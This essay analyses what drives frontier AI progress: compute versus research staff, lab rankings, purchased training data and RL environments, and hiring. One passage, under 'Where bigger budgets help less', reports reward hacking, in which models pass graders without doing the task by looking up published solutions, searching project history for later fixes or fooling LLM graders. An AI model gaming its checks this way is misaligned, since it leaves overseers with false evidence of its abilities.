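Tadepalli models the speed of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI increases research labor 1.9-fold and Anthropic increases its research compute by the same factor, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. The extra labor alone would have made it only about 1.4 times as fast, so AI accounts for a little under half of the increase.

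Anthropic's spending gives this argument some support. Its compute and infrastructure bill roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but part of the increase went to serving customers and paying higher prices, so research compute may have grown much less.

The disagreement has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the acceleration must also plausibly come from automated research rather than from more compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, which would make such disputes easier to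 settle.

If METR is right, the formula's assumption about labor had begun to fail by October 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the roughly twofold speedup rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would prevent AI researchers from accelerating progress. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, especially if new algorithms work well only at larger scales. Tadepalli's argument weakens Davidson's first conclusion, because a lab that buys more compute as its labor grows hasn't shown what added labor can do without added compute.

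Automated research doesn't necessarily make money less important. In Tadepalli's equation, a lab with more capable automated researchers gains more from each additional chip, because it has more good experiments to run.

### Labs with more compute don't always lead

If compute determined capability, the labs with the most compute would have the best models. The table compares each lab's compute at the end of 2025 with its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by mid-August 2026. The last column shows how much earlier a record-setting model had scored at least as high. The scores and compute estimates come from Epoch AI, and the estimates cover only the five labs with the most compute.

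| Lab | H100-equivalents (millions) | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.00 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Grok 4.6 | 156 | 6 |
| Moonshot | – | Kimi K3 | 157 | 4 |
| Alibaba | – | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156 | 5 |
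| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155 | 6 |
| Z.ai | – | GLM-5.2 | 152 | 7 |
| MiniMax | – | MiniMax-M3 | 148 | 10 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because most scores have a margin of error of two or three points in either direction, equivalent to about two months of progress. Google's entry comes from its smaller Flash line, so it may understate what the company could do.

A lab does seem to need a lot of compute to build leading models. Epoch AI counts 23 models since GPT-4 that set a record among either reasoning or non-reasoning models. All of them came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025. But their success probably also helped them raise money for chips.

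Within that group, more compute didn't guarantee a better model. Anthropic spent at most about half as much as OpenAI on research compute in 2025, yet it took the lead in June 2026. OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic set another record with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published later that month, rated OpenAI's newest model about equal to Fable 5.2.

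The formula helps explain why a twofold difference in compute is hard to notice. A lab with half as much compute but the same algorithms would have a time horizon about 27 percent shorter. When horizons double every four months, it would be less than two months behind. Even if it had to find all its own algorithms with half the experimental compute, it would be about three and a half months behind. A well-timed release or a few better research decisions can easily outweigh a gap of that size.

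SpaceXAI shows more clearly that chips aren't enough. By June 2026, its Colossus 2 had more computing capacity than any other single data center, but Grok 4.6, released that August, was still about six months behind the frontier. Later versions of Grok will be a fairer test, because a new data center takes time to produce a better model. Meta's results, discussed later along with its hiring, were also weaker than its compute would suggest.

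SpaceXAI has also rented capacity to Anthropic, which makes ownership of data centers an even worse guide to who will build the best models. Money spent by a weaker lab can still speed up frontier research if a stronger lab uses the chips.

### Followers on small budgets

Chinese labs have far less compute than the American leaders, but several are only months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored the best models from SpaceXAI and Meta in July 2026. The gap hasn't widened as American budgets have grown. The best Chinese model was about seven months behind in November 2025 and four months behind in July 2026, although errors in the scores could explain the change. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI puts the best openly downloadable model, from Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leaders.

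These results seem to weaken the case that progress requires enormous spending. One reply is that followers benefit from experiments that leaders paid for, because they can read published research, see which approaches succeed, and train on the outputs of leading models. Since labs use most of their research compute on experiments, a follower who knew exactly what to build could avoid most of the cost.

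OpenAI's o1-preview showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce much stronger reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 outscored it four months later, after a reinforcement-learning stage that cost only about $1 million. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distillation, which would be a more direct form of copying if the accusation is right.

The formula gives a rough check on this reply. At the spending rates reported for 2025, OpenAI's research budget was 22 to 29 times as large as Z.ai's and 42 to 56 times as large as MiniMax's. The table gives estimates of how far behind each lab should be if horizons double every four months.

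| Lab | Expected lag with the leaders' algorithms | Expected lag with only its own algorithms | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 8–9 months | 16–17 months | 7 months |
| MiniMax | 10–11 months | 19–21 months | 10 months |

Both labs are about as far behind as the calculation predicts if they have the leaders' algorithms. Without those algorithms, the predicted lags are roughly twice as long. This supports the reply, but two labs are too few to settle it. The calculation also applies a γ estimated from older models to a faster, more recent trend, and the actual lags come from a different measure of capability. With a seven-month doubling time, the predicted lags would be much longer.

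Gundlach and colleagues found that the best algorithms work better at large scale. If so, borrowed ideas should help a small lab less, and followers should trail by more than the first column suggests, though training on the leaders' outputs might make up the difference. Followers also seem to do their own research, since only a small share of Z.ai's budget went to final training runs.

The success of low-budget followers is therefore weak evidence that a lab could advance the frontier on a small budget. No Chinese lab had set a record on Epoch AI's index by August 2026, so nobody has yet shown that a small budget can sustain progress without a leader to learn from. But because followers catch up, the leaders' spending buys them only a limited head start, roughly four to ten months on recent evidence.

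## Buying training data and practice tasks

Labs behind the frontier can train on the outputs of stronger models, but the leading lab must find its training material elsewhere. Early language models learned mostly from text on the public web, which cost little. Labs now also pay for work by human experts, licenses for text and code, and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring.

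Licensed text mostly goes into pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next word and picks up facts. Expert-written answers give the model examples to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Experts can also grade the model's own answers. The lab then trains a second model to predict those grades and uses its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. Software usually grades the model's attempts in an environment, so the model can practise many thousands of times without a person checking each one.

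### How much labs spend

| Purchase | Reported size |
|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue | $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about $2 billion a year by June |
| Surge AI's revenue | More than $1 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI's revenue | $870 million in 2024 |
| OpenAI's license from News Corp | About $50 million a year |
| Google's license from Reddit | About $60 million a year |
| Amazon's license from the *New York Times* | $20–25 million a year |
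| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion, once |
| Anthropic's spending on environments | From tens of millions of dollars a year to over $1 billion |

Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to produce and grade training material. About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue came from developers of general AI models, and the company paid about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and that 茄子 (2026) describes in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

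Reuters reported the totals for Surge and Scale in July 2025, and they may be far off by now. Scale lost large customers after Meta bought nearly half of it. The Chinese market looks much smaller. Osawa reports in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that a Chinese counterpart to Surge had only $30 million in orders when it reached that valuation. Chinese labs tend to find vendors' data poor and build their own, according to *The data industry is still immature*.

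In a September 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 each for some 480,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The total is far larger than the licensing deals, but Anthropic got no license in return. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. If other courts agree, a lab can train on a book for the price of one copy, and licenses will matter mainly for material that isn't on sale, such as Reddit's archive.

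Spending on environments is the least certain figure. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's actual spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions a year, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. *The data industry is still immature* mentions reports that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI spend hundreds of millions a year. Hundreds of millions is a reasonable guess for 2026, since the $1 billion was only under discussion and Wing VC counted only some vendors.

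In internal forecasts, OpenAI once projected spending $500 million on training data in one year and expected the cost to fall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Mercor's growth suggests the industry's spending has risen instead.

Spending on training data and practice tasks is small next to spending on compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Over the year to September 2026, it was roughly $21 billion. Spending $1 billion on environments would equal about 5 percent of that, and $200 million would equal 1 percent. At their latest reported rates, Mercor, Surge and Scale together take in about $4 billion a year from all their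 customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic alone are on course to spend about $79 billion on compute in 2026.

Training data and practice tasks take a small share of the budget, but a shortage of them can hold back the rest, as a missing electrical transformer can delay a data center. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and startups that build reinforcement learning environments for Epoch AI, call creating good tasks a key bottleneck, because without them a lab wastes much of the compute it uses for reinforcement learning.

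### From order to trained model

A lab that wants its model to get better at office work might need a simulated spreadsheet program for the model to practice on. It can hire a specialist startup, go to a larger data company such as Mercor or Surge, or have its own engineers build the simulation. The price depends mainly on how closely the copy has to match the original. Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as the messaging program Slack.

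The vendor then writes tasks, perhaps hundreds for one spreadsheet program. Each has a prompt, such as an instruction to make a pivot table of revenue by region from a raw dataset, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. A second expert may solve the task without seeing the answer, to prove that it is possible. The vendor also needs many rounds to find and close loopholes that would let a model score well without doing the work.

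Now the model practises. Say it attempts the pivot table 64 times and succeeds 16 times. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. In a simplified version of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, each attempt counts by how far it is from the average:

Credit = score − average score of the group

Each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The lab repeats this across thousands of tasks.

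If all 64 attempts succeed, or all fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing, so tasks have to match the model's ability. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3 percent. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73 percent chance of including at least one success when the success rate is 2 percent, but only a 6 percent chance when it is 0.1 percent. A lab might also drop a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. As the model improves, fewer tasks remain useful, so the lab has to keep buying harder ones to continue training it.

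This kind of practice uses a lot of compute relative to how much the model learns. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares it with pretraining, in which the model learns from every token (word fragment) it predicts. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single score.

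### What one task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. Practising on it can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the compute for a task whose attempts average 500,000 tokens, with 64 attempts per training run and tokens valued at $15 per million:

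500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If the lab uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that paying only $100 for such a task makes little sense, because a bad task wastes compute worth far more than the lab saved on the purchase. They founded Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have an interest in persuading labs to pay more.

Their reasoning is sound if enough cheap tasks are unusable. Suppose half of $200 tasks are usable, compared with 95 percent of $2,000 tasks, and the lab discovers the bad ones only after training on them.

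| Price of task | Compute per task | Share usable | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $240 | 50% | $880 |
| $2,000 | $240 | 95% | $2,360 |
| $200 | $2,400 | 50% | $5,200 |
| $2,000 | $2,400 | 95% | $4,630 |

When each task gets little practice, cheap tasks are better value than expensive ones. When practice costs ten times as much, expensive tasks become slightly better value, and their advantage grows as attempts get longer.

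The estimate of $2,400 is probably too high. It values tokens at the price customers pay, which includes the seller's profit, and it assumes transcripts five times as long as was typical when Erdil and colleagues wrote. Labs can also try each task a few times before a full run and throw out those that are too easy or impossible. These trials are less likely to catch a grader that a model will later learn to fool.

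Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain found mostly lower prices. One reason, according to Mechanize itself, is that training takes so many tasks that labs tend to buy cheaper ones in bulk and pay more for evaluations, which researchers read closely.

At a large enough scale, compute limits how many cheap tasks a lab can use. A billion dollars buys 5 million tasks at $200 each or 500,000 at $2,000 each. If practising on a task takes $2,400 of compute, practising on all 5 million would cost $12 billion, more than half of Anthropic's compute bill for the year to September 2026. Practising on the 500,000 would cost $1.2 billion.

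Two founders say exclusive rights to practice tasks cost four to five times as much as shared rights. When a lab buys shared rights, its competitors can buy the same tasks, which speeds up the field without giving any lab a lead.

### Do the gains carry over?

One of the clearest experiments on human-written data is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, then trained versions of GPT-3 on their work. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. The trained models also improved on some requests in other languages and about computer code, though both were rare in the contractors'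 data. Much of this gain, however, came from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they previously couldn't do no matter how much compute they used for reasoning.

Gains from reinforcement learning don't spread evenly across fields. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained open models on 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved even when the models were trained on other fields. Performance in logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved much only when the models were trained on those fields directly.

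DeepSeek found a similar limit in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025). Practice in more than 1,800 artificial environments improved the model's scores on tests of tool use that weren't part of the training, but practice limited to coding and web search did not. So a model can learn something general from a varied set of tasks, but practice in two popular fields doesn't improve its performance on everything else. The founder who told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer poorly had an interest in selling other kinds, but these experiments are consistent with that claim.

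The evidence for frontier models is less direct. Epoch AI finds that models' benchmark scores are correlated across fields, which could mean that skills transfer or that labs with bigger models and budgets improve in every field at once. *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index. Practice that raises benchmark scores evidently doesn't teach models everything a job requires, though the test can't separate the effects of purchased practice from those of other training.

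### One field after another

If AI models need separate practice for each field, a lab could buy practice tasks for every field. Suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations and each needs 10,000 tasks. If each task costs $2,000 to build and $2,400 to train on, the total would be $44 billion, less than 5 percent of a year's AI investment. Companies are already moving in this direction. Barber and Denain report that after an early focus on mathematics and code, tasks based on business software, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, are growing rapidly.

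Other observers see this spending as a sign of weakness, since a person can learn a new job without 10,000 graded exercises and 64 attempts at each. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in late 2025 that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, labs have little reason to build these skills in beforehand, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. Mercor's forecast fits the second possibility. The company expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from AI startups and large companies, many of them paying to evaluate and train models for their own work. That market would be smaller if general models could learn a company's work on their own.

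The purchases make more sense than Patel's dilemma suggests. A lab can earn money from a model that can do accounting long before it has one that can learn accounting in a week, and spend that money on research into better learning. But the $44 billion calculation assumes that experts can write down the tasks in advance. That's plausible for expense reports but much less so for new research, where nobody yet knows the answer. Buying practice tasks therefore seems more likely to produce AI that automates many existing jobs than AI that handles unfamiliar ones.

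It is unclear whether better environments can push progress above its trend, since environments have been improving all along and part of their effect is already in the trend. Some optimists argued that early reinforcement learning had relied on poor environments, so good ones would produce a jump. The essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* mocks this argument. Time horizons did then grow unusually fast in 2026, but labs were also using more compute and getting more help from AI in their research, so better environments can't be given all the credit.

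### Where bigger budgets help less

Models sometimes find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking. A coding model may look up a published solution, or search the project's history for the later change that fixed the bug. Training then reinforces the cheating. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of a good environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Money pays for more testing, but a stronger model may find a loophole that the testers missed.

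Experts are easier to find than managers who can get good work out of them. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", and that supervising them and checking quality was the main obstacle to growth. Using outside vendors also has risks. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach. Labs are doing more of the work themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

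Many fields have no set of correct answers to grade a model against. Even in programming, unit tests can confirm that code works but not that another engineer will find it easy to maintain. A lab can have a language model grade such work against criteria written by experts, but the model being trained may learn to fool that grader too. It may take years to learn whether a business strategy or a scientific hunch was right, and a lab can't get that result sooner by paying a vendor.

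Models can now write practice tasks, as they did for DeepSeek's artificial environments. This shifts spending from experts to compute and could make practice much cheaper, but it also makes quality harder to judge. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are buggy, AI-written and useless for training. Another worried that contractors paid for their expertise were having a chatbot do the work.

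## What a growing workforce adds

AI labs spend far more on staff than on practice tasks. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Most of the increase came from stock compensation.

### Counting the people

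The table combines press reports with Anthropic's filing. The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's *Pro Weekly* and the November 2025 figure from Pasricha's *Anthropic* (2025). Tetley (2026) reported OpenAI's headcount in March 2026 and its plan for the end of the year.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| End of 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | – | 940 |
| November 2025 | – | more than 2,000 |
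| March 2026 | 4,500 | – |
| September 2026 | – | 5,300 |
| End of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | – |

Since the end of 2023, Anthropic's staff has grown about 2.8-fold a year and OpenAI's about 2.2-fold. An earlier estimate based on Epoch AI's data put OpenAI's growth lower, at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, and Anthropic's at about threefold. Neither company can grow this fast for long. At 2.8-fold a year, Anthropic would have more than 300,000 employees by late 2030, more than Microsoft had in 2025.

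Google DeepMind's staff are harder to count because Alphabet doesn't report them separately. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses DeepMind's own financial statements, which run to 2023 and give its total spending on staff. Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team that year, so a longer series would show a jump caused by the merger rather than by growth in the field's workforce.

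Company headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and support staff as well as researchers, so Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the research share stayed constant. That is doubtful for a company like Anthropic, which presumably needed many people to handle new customers as its revenue grew 14-fold in a year. Outside estimates can also be far off. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 617 employees for 2023, twice the number in press reports, although its figure of 4,747 for June 2026 fits the filing well.

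The size of the field as a whole depends on who qualifies as an AI researcher. The Canadian company Element AI found about 22,400 people who published at leading conferences in 2018, and about 478,000 with AI skills or jobs on LinkedIn in 2020. The conference count leaves out researchers whose employers keep their work secret, a group that now includes much of the staff at frontier labs. The LinkedIn count includes many people who apply AI without advancing it.

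The numbers of papers and doctorates have grown much more slowly than the labs. Stanford's *AI Index* counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, growth of about 9 percent a year. In such counts, a paper with a minor result adds as much as the paper that introduced the transformer. Paper counts are also becoming a worse measure of human effort as AI helps to write papers. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August.

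The *AI Index* also reported that 19 percent of new US computer science PhD graduates specialized in AI in 2021, up from 10 percent in 2010. That is about 400 of the roughly 2,000 people who graduate each year. Anthropic alone added more than 3,000 employees between November 2025 and September 2026, so the labs aren't relying on new American AI PhDs. They also hire from abroad, from other technology companies and from other sciences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described recruiting theoretical physicists "who learn fast", according to Contrary Research.

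### Twice the researchers, less than twice the progress

When a lab doubles its research staff, some of the new people try ideas that colleagues are already testing. Economists allow for this by raising research effort to a power λ of at most 1. If λ is 0.75, for example, twice the effort produces only 1.7 times the progress.

The larger staff also has to share the lab's computing power. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that a 1 percent increase in OpenAI's research labor, with compute fixed, raises research effort by about 0.67 percent. Doubling the staff would then raise effort 1.6-fold, but progress would rise only about 1.4-fold because some work would be duplicated.

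Newcomers need training too, and the people best able to train them are already doing the most valuable research. At least about 60 percent of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the previous November. Amodei said in late 2024 that the company had deliberately slowed hiring after growing from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, because "talent density beats talent mass". Its staff has since grown more than fivefold.

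Ideas get harder to find, even for a lab that hires perfectly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity as the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce. Their best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by about 7 percent a year. They found that research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years.

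Easy ideas may be running out much faster in algorithms than they did in chips. Each doubling of chip density took about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. With λ/β at 0.95, the estimate for OpenAI used earlier, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about twice as much research input as the last (2^(1/0.95) = 2.07). The chip figure is based on more than 40 years of data, but the AI figure comes from a short history at one lab, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

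On these numbers, a lab that doubles its research staff once, without buying more compute, eventually has algorithms about 1.6 times as efficient as it would have had otherwise (2^(0.67 × 0.95)). Progress then returns to its old rate. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the extra staff puts the lab about five months ahead.

### What staff growth contributes

The formula that converts compute growth into time-horizon growth left out researchers. In an appendix, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds them:

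growth(Y) = γ × [growth(C) + (λ/β) × ((1 − α) × growth(C) + α × growth(L))]

Y is the time horizon, C is compute and L is the number of researchers. The labor share, α, is the 0.67 from above. Growth again means the change in the logarithm, so fourfold growth in compute counts as 1.39 and 1.6-fold growth in staff as 0.47. The bracket then has three parts:

- Larger training runs: 1.39
- More compute for experiments: 0.95 × 0.33 × 1.39 = 0.43
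- More researchers: 0.95 × 0.67 × 0.47 = 0.30

The three parts add up to 2.12, and staff growth accounts for 14 percent of that. The elasticity γ multiplies all three, so it doesn't affect their shares. With γ at 0.454, the time horizon grows 2.6-fold a year. It would grow 2.3-fold a year if the lab stopped adding researchers.

In the appendix's calculations, compute accounts for most of the growth in the time horizon because it grows faster than staff and is an input to both training and experiments. Halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, compared with about 7 percent for halving staff growth.

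The answer depends on the labor share and on how fast the lab hires. Tadepalli's model of Anthropic, described earlier, uses a labor share of 0.55. All rows assume that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Labor share (α) | Yearly staff growth | Staff's part of time-horizon growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.6-fold | 14% |
| 0.55 | 1.6-fold | 11% |
| 0.33 | 1.6-fold | 6% |
| 0.67 | 2.2-fold (OpenAI since 2023) | 22% |
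| 0.67 | 2.8-fold (Anthropic since 2023) | 26% |

The last two rows are probably too high, since they treat every new employee as a researcher.

All of these calculations assume that extra compute can at least partly make up for missing researchers. If it can't, whichever is scarcer sets the pace of research. In that case, the time horizon grows 2.3-fold a year in a lab short of people, with staff growth accounting for about a quarter of that, while hiring contributes nothing in a lab short of compute.

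### Short of people or short of compute?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labs can substitute between compute and staff. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and checked how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if a lab can readily use more compute in place of staff, or the reverse, and near 0 if it needs both in fixed proportions.

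They got 2.58 when they counted research compute in the ordinary way, but −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a lab could afford at nearly the size of its largest model. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates conflict because a unit of compute got much cheaper, while frontier models grew so large that each experiment near their size got more expensive.

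Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of some of the best algorithms appear only at large scale, which favors the second version. The data can't settle the question, partly because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realize.

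Even if labs need both compute and labor, a large increase in labor could still help. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, which makes the two mild complements. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before compute prevented further gains. With an elasticity near zero, the same researchers might add almost nothing.

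Labs' budgets are another kind of evidence. Under the formula that uses α, a lab gets the most research for its money by spending a share α of its research budget on people. A labor share of 0.67 would mean spending twice as much on researchers as on their compute, but labs' spending is closer to the reverse. The figures for the two Chinese labs come from Epoch AI.

| Lab and period | Staff ($ million) | Research compute ($ million) | Staff's share |
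|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (salaries only) | 700 | 5,000 | 12% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 48 | 142 | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 72 | 183 | 28% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 3,152 | at least 6,000 | at most 34% |

Most of these staff figures include people who do no research, so the true shares are lower still. One explanation is that 0.67 is too high, in which case hiring matters even less than the one-seventh estimate suggests. Another is that labs want to spend more on researchers but can't find enough good ones. Very large pay packages for a few elite researchers fit that explanation, but they don't show that labs are short of ordinary research staff.

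Anthropic's spending has since moved further toward compute. Its employee compensation was $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per worker each month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That was only about 8 percent above the average for the previous two quarters, while spending on compute and infrastructure, some of it for customers, more than doubled.

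OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. It also reports that when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, making up about 85 percent of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if compute was the tighter limit. The report doesn't say how valuable those experiments were.

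### Research labor bought as compute

AI agents blur the distinction between hiring and buying chips. In January 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent usage used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. In October, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use had recently been doubling about every month. Willison (2026) suspects that much of the increase came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

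$107,000 a month is about $5,100 per working day, so agents for the median OpenAI researcher cost about an eighth as much as an average Anthropic employee. Three more doublings would make the two costs nearly equal.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human research. Nobody knows how much useful work an agent does in that time. If an agent does a fifth as much in a workday as a person, the agents add 62 percent to OpenAI's research labor, about as much as a year of hiring at the 1.6-fold rate. Adding them to a year of such hiring would raise labor's share of time-horizon growth from 14 to 25 percent. Labs would record much of that labor as compute in their accounts, so headcount would become a poor guide to how much research a lab can do.

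Agents still can't do the whole job. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once, and agents do very little of the high-level planning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by dividing research into tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology makes agents cheaper to run and shrinks the human-only share. Because the tasks complement one another, cheaper agents help less and less unless they also learn to do more of the tasks.

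Counting code exaggerates the effect for the same reason. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day (Rolfes, 2026, *Anthropic*), but METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up only 1.9-fold.

Monthly doubling also can't last. If 4,500 people each used $600 worth of agents a day, 250 days a year, the bill would be $675 million, or a little over 1 percent of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Heavy users raise the average above that, though running the agents costs OpenAI less than customers would pay. Five more doublings would bring the bill to about $22 billion. Agents would then compete with experiments and customers for the same chips, so a compute shortage would also reduce the supply of research labor.

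The supply of new human researchers may shrink. US undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, and graduate programs have lost 27 percent of their students in two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The decline is unlikely to affect frontier labs soon, because they employ a small share of the profession and recruit worldwide. Most students who chose another subject in 2026 would have graduated around 2030, and those who went on to a doctorate would have finished in the mid-2030s. The decline would matter most if AI agents still needed as much human direction then as they do now.

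## Bidding for a few elite researchers

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began asking outsiders for advice, including Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reports that Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo two days after they spoke. Its first principle was talent density, or as Zuckerberg put it, "you don't need a lot of people". Meta then began bidding for a small number of people.

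In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, valuing the company at more than $29 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Wang moved to Meta with a small group of colleagues to lead what became Meta Superintelligence Labs. The shares carry no votes (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025), so Meta didn't get control of Scale. It got part of a business with real revenue, but the deal damaged that business. Google and Microsoft began taking their work elsewhere because they didn't want a rival's partner handling their data, according to Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*. If the stake lost half its value, Meta in effect paid about $7 billion for Wang, his colleagues and a closer relationship with Scale.

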